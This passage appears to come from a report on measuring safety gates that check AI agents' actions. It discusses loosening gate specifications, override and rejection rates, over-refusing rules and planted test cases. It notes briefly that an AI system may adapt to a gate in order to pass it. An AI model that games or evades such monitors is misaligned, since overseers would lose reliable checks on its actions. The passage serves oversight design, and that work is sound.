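An explanation for a rejection is useful only if it is accurate. The verifier in *PolicyGuard* accepted an agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, but the simulated booking system then refused the payment because the balance was too low. A language model can give an equally plausible wrong reason for a rejection. A counterexample from a formal checker is more reliable because somebody can run it to check it.

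### Pressure on the specification

People who cannot override a gate can still press whoever writes its specification to loosen the requirements, for example by asking for a higher limit on acceptable risk, a shorter list of situations to consider or an exemption for one type of output. Plant operators who move an alarm's limit do much the same, as do developers who pre-approve every command that starts with "python". Ammann notes that as verification improves, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people have to understand and audit both.

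Some of this pressure is useful. A rule that refuses 95.9% of the calls in successful work should change. A looser specification can also protect better than a stricter one that people often override. A gate that detects 90% of dangerous outputs and is never overridden stops far more of them than a gate that detects 99% but has half of its correct rejections overridden.

Loosening the specification is more dangerous than one override, because it applies to every later output and leaves no override in the log. Outputs that used to fail now pass with a valid certificate. The rejection rate and the override rate both fall, so the gate appears to be improving. A nurse who scans a copied bar code creates a similarly misleading record, though each scan affects only one patient.

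Yu and colleagues tested new rules on recordings of the agent working without a gate, and flagged any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls it governed in successful runs. When somebody asks to loosen a rule, a developer could likewise count the safe and dangerous outputs in the recordings that the change would release. The developer also has to decide who may approve the change. If the company that sells the outputs also writes the specification, each false rejection hurts the company, while a miss may harm other people. Ammann leaves open how the people affected should take part in setting acceptable risks.

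### What to measure

Hospitals and plants have measured alarms for decades, and four of their measures would suit an AI gate.

| Measure for the gate | What it copies | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate, by cause | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | One output can cause several rejections, because the AI system resubmits it |
| Share of rejections upheld on review | Pharmacists' checks of overridden drug alerts | A patient's chart often settles the question, but reviewers may not understand an AI system's output |
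| Override rate, by reason | The reasons that doctors select or type | People may change the specification or use an ungated system instead |
| Detection of planted test cases | Simulated patients and scripted plant faults | An AI system or an attacker may adapt to the gate, unlike a drug interaction |

*ToolGate* (2026) shows how to report a rejection rate by cause. Its gate checks an AI agent's requests to use software tools, and it intercepted about 29.4% of them on one difficult benchmark. Invented names or values accounted for 8.4% of all requests, wrong formats for 5.1%, missing earlier steps for 4.1%, and checks on the tools' results for 11.8%. Engineers can use this breakdown to decide what to fix, but it does not show how many rejections prevented harm, because a wrong format may be harmless. A gate that demands proofs should also report how many failures came from a time limit and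 how many with a counterexample.

The rejection rate also determines the reviewers' workload. At the industrial limit of two alarms every ten minutes, one person would need about 42 hours to review the 509 rejections. This is only a rough guide, because the limit was set for operators who are also running a plant. Reviewers without that duty might work faster, but each rejection may take much longer than an alarm.

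Independent reviewers should judge a random sample of rejected outputs to find out how many rejections were right. They should also judge some outputs that passed, without being told which are which, so that they cannot simply agree with the gate or assume that it is wrong. The criteria need to stay the same from year to year because, as in the studies of drug alerts, two teams with different criteria could reach very different answers.

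Each override should include a reason, and someone should later check whether it was true. Prescribers in Boston who promised to monitor a patient did so only about a third of the time. The override log should also record changes to the specification, exemptions and periods when somebody switched the gate off, because people can use any of these instead of an override.

Ordinary records cannot show how many dangerous outputs get through. In the example, about one in every 95,000 outputs the gate passes is dangerous, so reviewers would have to read tens of thousands to find one. The records are also a poor measure of how people respond to correct rejections. If people overrode 5 of the 10 correct rejections, the true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

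Planted cases solve much of this problem. The developer inserts outputs known to be dangerous, makes sure none can take effect, and records whether the gate rejects them and whether people let the rejections stand. One set of cases measures both factors in the protection formula. If people let 30 planted rejections in a row stand, the developer can be about 95% confident that they override fewer than 10% of rejections like those.

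Planting dangerous outputs also changes the override rate it is used to measure, because more of the rejections are then correct. If the developer planted 500 among the 10,000, about half of the rejections would be right, and people would have more reason to read them. This could be a benefit, but it would mean nearly twice as much reviewing. The measured override rate would apply only to a gate that keeps planting them at that rate. Planted cases also leave out any dangers the developer has not thought of, and a specification may well omit the same ones.
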